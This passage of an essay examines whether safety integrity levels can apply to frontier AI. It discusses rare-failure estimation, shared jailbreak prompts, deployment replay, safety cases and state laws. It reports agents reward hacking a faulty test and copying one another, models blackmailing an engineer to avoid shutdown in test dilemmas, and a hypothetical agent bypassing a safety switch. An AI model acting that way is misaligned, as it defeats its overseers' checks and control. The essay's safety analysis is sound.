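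She describes a domain by five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm can arise, protected characteristics such as race or age, and the assets at stake. Assessors work through combinations of these to find hazards. In one example, the application is health and the harm arises through the training data, which represent patients with darker skin poorly, so a classifier overlooks their skin cancers. The assessors rate each hazard by severity and frequency, add safeguards, and rate it again until no unacceptable risk remains.

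This makes the task finite but doesn't supply the frequencies. Khlaaf calls estimating them an open problem, because a model's design determines how it learns, not what it learns. Someone also has to enforce the domain. A bank can declare that its chatbot is for questions about accounts, but a customer can still ask about explosives, and the question will reach the model unless a filter blocks it.

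### Ten harmful acts a week

Suppose a model gives working instructions for a nerve agent in 1 of 100 million conversations. By the 3/n bound, testers need about 300 million independent conversations without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher. If people hold a billion conversations a week with the model, it will give such instructions about ten times a week.

If a conversation lasts ten minutes on average, the same rate is 6 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour of conversation, which is in the band for SIL 3, the second-strictest level. But a billion such conversations a week add up to about 167 million hours, so even the upper limit of SIL 4, 10⁻⁸ per hour, would allow 1.7 failures a week. The SIL bands limit how often one safety function fails at one installation, and a plant has only a few machines of each kind. A tolerable rate for a model that serves much of the world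 would have to account for the number of users and the fact that one nerve agent attack could kill far more people than one rotating blade.

A large developer might be able to generate 300 million test conversations, about two days' traffic in this example, but judging them is harder. If an automated grader wrongly flags 1 harmless conversation in 10,000, people have to read about 30,000 transcripts. If it also misses half of the harmful conversations, the test needs 600 million conversations to support the same claim.

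### Estimating a rare failure from a small sample

Unlike the camera's network, chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question asked 10,000 times may get 9,999 refusals and one set of dangerous instructions. Such a chatbot has a true probability of failure on a fixed question, so statistical methods suit it better than they suited the camera's network.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful questions without trying to bypass their safety training. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it always picked the most likely next word. When it picked words partly at random and answered each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions.

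To avoid so much sampling, they alter the model's internal activity to create a version that gives harmful answers often. They then weight each harmful answer from this version by how much less likely the original model was to write it, a technique called importance sampling:

estimate = average of (original model's probability of the answer ÷ altered model's probability of the answer), with harmless answers counted as zero

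If half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them, the estimated probability that the original gives a harmful answer is 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues can estimate probabilities of about this size from 500 samples. Their results match those of ordinary sampling, but their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

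The method can fail if the altered model rarely writes a kind of harmful answer that the original model does write, because a small sample will probably miss it. Each estimate also applies to only one wording of the question, and Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording can change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) estimates how often models fail after developers have trained them further for a special purpose. The method reverses and exaggerates the change made by this training until failures become common, measures the failure rate there, and extrapolates back to the real model. If the rate fell from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 and then 1 in 1,000 over equal steps, two more steps would bring it to 1 in 100,000. This assumes that the trend continues through the unmeasured range, and the paper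 attributes one close match partly to luck.

A third method extrapolates from the worst questions in a small test to the worst ones in a large deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate for each test question the probability p of an unwanted answer. They assume that the highest p among n questions follows

−ln p = c × n⁻ᵏ

and fit c and k to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose that the worst question among 100 fails once in 10⁶ attempts, and the worst among 1,000 once in 10⁴. Ten times as many questions have reduced the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third, and the formula reduces it by a third again at every further tenfold increase. The worst question among 10,000 should then fail once in about 460 attempts, and the worst among 100,000 once in about 60.

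Forecasts of misuse at 90,000 questions, based on a test of 900, were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all test sizes in the main misuse experiment, the share was 72%. The average error across those sizes was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some of the other 28% must have been very wrong. A SIL band is a factor of ten wide, so forecasts with errors this large could not reliably place a model in one.

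Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. They expect the method to extend to larger deployments but lacked the resources to check. Going from 1,000 test questions to a billion conversations is a millionfold increase, which is beyond the range they checked.

### Replaying past conversations

All these methods need questions that resemble the ones users will ask. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take theirs from real conversations with an earlier OpenAI model. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, let the new model write the next reply, and have an AI grader look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates of misbehaviour. This partly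 answers Khlaaf, because a developer can sample the mixture of uses without being able to list them.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, and the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a behaviour they call calculator hacking when the real figure was 35.2. They traced the largest errors mainly to differences between the test environment and the real one, such as software tools that behaved differently. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that its rates would equal those of the previous model.

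The smallest rate at which they expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour was about 0.003%. At a billion conversations a week, misbehaviour that occurred just under 30,000 times a week could go undetected. The method is therefore useful for common misbehaviour but provides little evidence about the nerve agent.

The study also casts doubt on two conditions for a SIL claim, that the item is fixed and that its operational profile is stable. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more during the life of one release than from one release to the next. Some of this variation may come from new system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, which would mean that the item changed even though its parameters did not. The remaining variation would mean that the operational profile was not stable.

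### Users who look for failures

People who walk up to the factory machine are not trying to hide from the camera, but some chatbot users work hard to get a forbidden answer. If a question has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing one, a script that asks it 30,000 times has a 95% chance of getting one. A user who tries different wordings may need far fewer attempts.

Users who find a prompt that produces harmful answers can also share it. Suppose someone publishes a prompt that works half the time, and 10,000 people try it once. That week the model gives 5,000 harmful answers instead of ten, although nobody has changed the model. The old figure of 1 in 100 million was correct for users who didn't know the prompt. A failure rate for this kind of harm depends on how hard people are searching for such prompts and what they have already found, and both can change within a day. Jones and colleagues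 do not resolve this problem, since their simulated attackers do not adapt to the model's answers.

Developers can instead measure how well their safeguards withstand attacks of known strength. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal, set in February, to find ways round the company's safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with bounties run from April to September on its biological weapons filters, and recorded the goal as completed on 6 October. This is meaningful evidence about attackers of similar ability, but state-sponsored teams could search harder, and Anthropic set the goal partly because it may one day face them.

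Industrial engineers already treat deliberate attacks separately from accidental failures. IEC 62443, a series of standards for the cybersecurity of control systems, grades protection by the skill and resources of the attacker it should withstand, and sets no failure rate.

### Agents that copy one another

The 3/n bound also requires independent trials, but agents that work together can influence one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by writing code the instructions forbade. Honest agents could instead submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

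In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each could see the code of six neighbours. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

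Failures that spread within a team can greatly increase the testing needed. Suppose agents work in teams of 256, and in one team in a million, cheating starts and spreads to 30% of the team, about 77 agents. The average rate is 3 × 10⁻⁷ per agent. If agents failed independently, testers could bound that rate by testing 10 million of them. Because the failures come in groups, testers have to count teams, and they need 3 million teams, or 768 million agents. The harm also happens all at once, which matters if the 77 agents have access to the same computer system.

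In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but this did not make the agents independent of one another. Of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record, 59 still cheated, even though the cheat they saw was nearly always marked as rejected. A developer who tested each agent alone and the reviewer separately would get good results for both and miss the problem.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only one kind of task. Cheating also did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and none of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks received a second problem. Still, similar behaviour seems to have spread through a real group of agents that shared a message board, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. The foundation cautions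 that the strength of the effect is unclear, because agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

### Alignment training as process evidence

Ordinary software gets its SIL from a trusted development process. Frontier developers also have a process, in which they use alignment training to make a model act in line with human values and its developer's intentions. To base an integrity claim on this process, assessors would need to know which training methods reliably produce good behaviour in situations the training did not include.

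*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect of safety training can depend heavily on the details of the training examples. The tests put Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas where, for example, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasoning about ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. Both sets of examples would meet a checklist requirement that a model be "trained on examples of correct behaviour".

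Training on similar dilemmas also did not improve results in separate, broader audits. Enlarging that training set to about 85 million tokens (short pieces of text) lowered the rate of misbehaviour to about 1%. Training on examples in which Claude advises people about their own ethical dilemmas achieved the same improvement with only 3 million tokens and did better in the broader audit. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training directly on a test is risky, because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. They acknowledge that their tests cannot rule out harmful actions in other situations.

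Training before the alignment stage can also affect a model's values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training, but the models adopted different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave. A record of the alignment stage alone would not reveal the cause. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic increasingly needs to study its models' inner workings to anticipate how training will shape their alignment.

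Lindsey also worries that inspectors will learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so inspectors have less text to check for bad intentions. Lindsey's team is developing ways to monitor the model's internal activity instead.

Alignment training still has some value as evidence. A fall from 22% to 3% is a real improvement, and Kutasov and colleagues have begun to identify which methods carry over. But training methods have no counterpart to IEC's tables of software techniques. Khlaaf adds that even perfect alignment would not be enough, because a system can do exactly what its developer intended and still harm someone.

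### What developers use in place of a level

Most leading developers base their safety policies on capability thresholds. They test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as give substantial help with a biological weapon, and commit to stricter safeguards if it can. Such a test needs far fewer trials than measuring a failure rate, because a few clear successes show that the capability exists. A negative result is weaker evidence, because the testers may have failed to bring out what the model can do.

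Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, introduced in 2023, are the thresholds that sound most like SILs. Anthropic based them on laboratory biosafety levels, which require stricter containment for more dangerous organisms. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic applied the level 3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Those safeguards protect the model's parameters against theft and limit the help it gives with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

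| | Safety integrity level | AI Safety Level |
|---|---|---|
| What it grades | How dependably a safety function must work | How strict the safeguards around a model must be |
| What raises it | A need for greater risk reduction | More dangerous capabilities |
| Where it applies | One complete safety function | A model and the company's protection of it |
| Permitted failure rate | A tenfold band for each level | None |

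A higher AI Safety Level indicates a more dangerous model with more protection around it. It does not measure how often the protection fails, and it cannot be converted into a SIL.

Developers can use a safety case to argue that the safeguards are good enough. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it from causing one, that it could cause one but is trustworthy, and that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The argument from inability is the simplest, but it stops holding as models improve. The argument from control resembles the case for a supervisor around a learned component. The argument from trustworthiness needs evidence about how the model behaves in unfamiliar situations, which alignment researchers do not yet have. The argument from AI advisers assumes that someone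 has already made the case that the advisers are trustworthy.

### What three American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), the state has opened registration for developers, and fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

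These laws regulate how developers manage risk but do not set a permitted failure rate. California's law, for instance, defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from one incident. It sets no numerical threshold for probability and requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". The developer writes its own framework, much as a car maker sets its own acceptance criterion under ISO 21448, so an auditor can confirm that a company followed a weak framework and still learn little about the model.

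The incident reports may be more useful to engineers. If developers also published how many conversations and agent tasks their models handled, outsiders could calculate rates for the kinds of failure that people notice. Without those totals, a rise from five reports to ten could mean that a model had become more dangerous or that twice as many people were using it.

### Should the limit be a number?

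Nuclear and aviation regulators use explicit risk figures, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark of one damaged reactor core in 10,000 reactor-years. Supporters of similar limits for AI can argue that every decision to release a model accepts some risk, and that a number lets the public see how much. A capability threshold leaves the accepted level of risk unstated, even though someone has to decide why that capability, and not a slightly weaker one, is too dangerous.

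Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, accept that argument but doubt the estimates. They recommend that companies define how much risk is too much, use that limit to choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when they decide about a model. They think regulators should explore risk thresholds too, because regulators have more legitimacy to set them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) similarly requires developers who sign it to define tiers of risk and state which are acceptable, but it does not set a common probability.

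Opponents argue that a number would give false confidence. A nuclear engineer can build an estimate from the failure records of pumps and valves. An analyst estimating the risk of a biological attack might instead multiply the probabilities that someone tries, that the model helps, that the attempt succeeds and that many people die. If each of the four estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the highest and lowest results differ by a factor of about 6,500. The four SIL bands together span a factor of 10,000, so the analyst could hardly rule out any level.

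The objection is convincing for catastrophes but much weaker for common failures. OpenAI can already estimate usable rates for some kinds of misbehaviour by replaying conversations, and a regulator could set limits on those rates. With a numerical limit for biological attacks, a regulator could state how much risk society is prepared to tolerate and show how far the evidence falls short. But if the limit were used as a pass mark, it would favour the developer whose analyst made the most optimistic estimate.

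### Certifying a safety function around the model

A company that wants a certificate now can leave the frontier model outside the safety function. Suppose a chemical plant uses a frontier model to control a reactor's temperature, and an ordinary temperature switch cuts off the heating above a fixed limit. Engineers can assign a SIL to the switch, its logic and the heater's power cut-off by the usual methods, as with the supervisor around a learned component. The model would probably fall into class III of ISO/IEC TR 5469, for which engineers know of no adequate methods, but here it only affects how often the switch has to act. If the engineers assume the highest possible frequency from the start, the developer can update the model without affecting the SIL claim.

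This is also the kind of bounded use that Khlaaf recommends. The application is a single reactor, the operators are known, and the hazard can be measured as a temperature.

An agent needs stricter separation than a camera does, because it may be able to reach the safeguard through other software. The plant must keep the switch's settings and passwords out of the agent's reach. Less obviously, an agent that plans the plant's maintenance could make the switch miss its target without anyone touching it, by repeatedly postponing its test. The hardware at the fenced machine would likewise miss its target if technicians tested it only every three years. The agent could also persuade a technician to bypass the switch.

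The certificate would cover overheating in that reactor, but not a toxic by-product that forms at a normal temperature, unless the engineers added a function that measures it. Outside the plant, many of the harms people worry about from frontier models have no simple measurement that could trigger a switch. A wrong dose in a medical answer looks like a correct one, and code that finds a weakness in a hospital's network may help a defender or an attacker. The certificate also would not cover theft of the model's parameters, or harm from agents that the developer runs internally before any customer receives the model.
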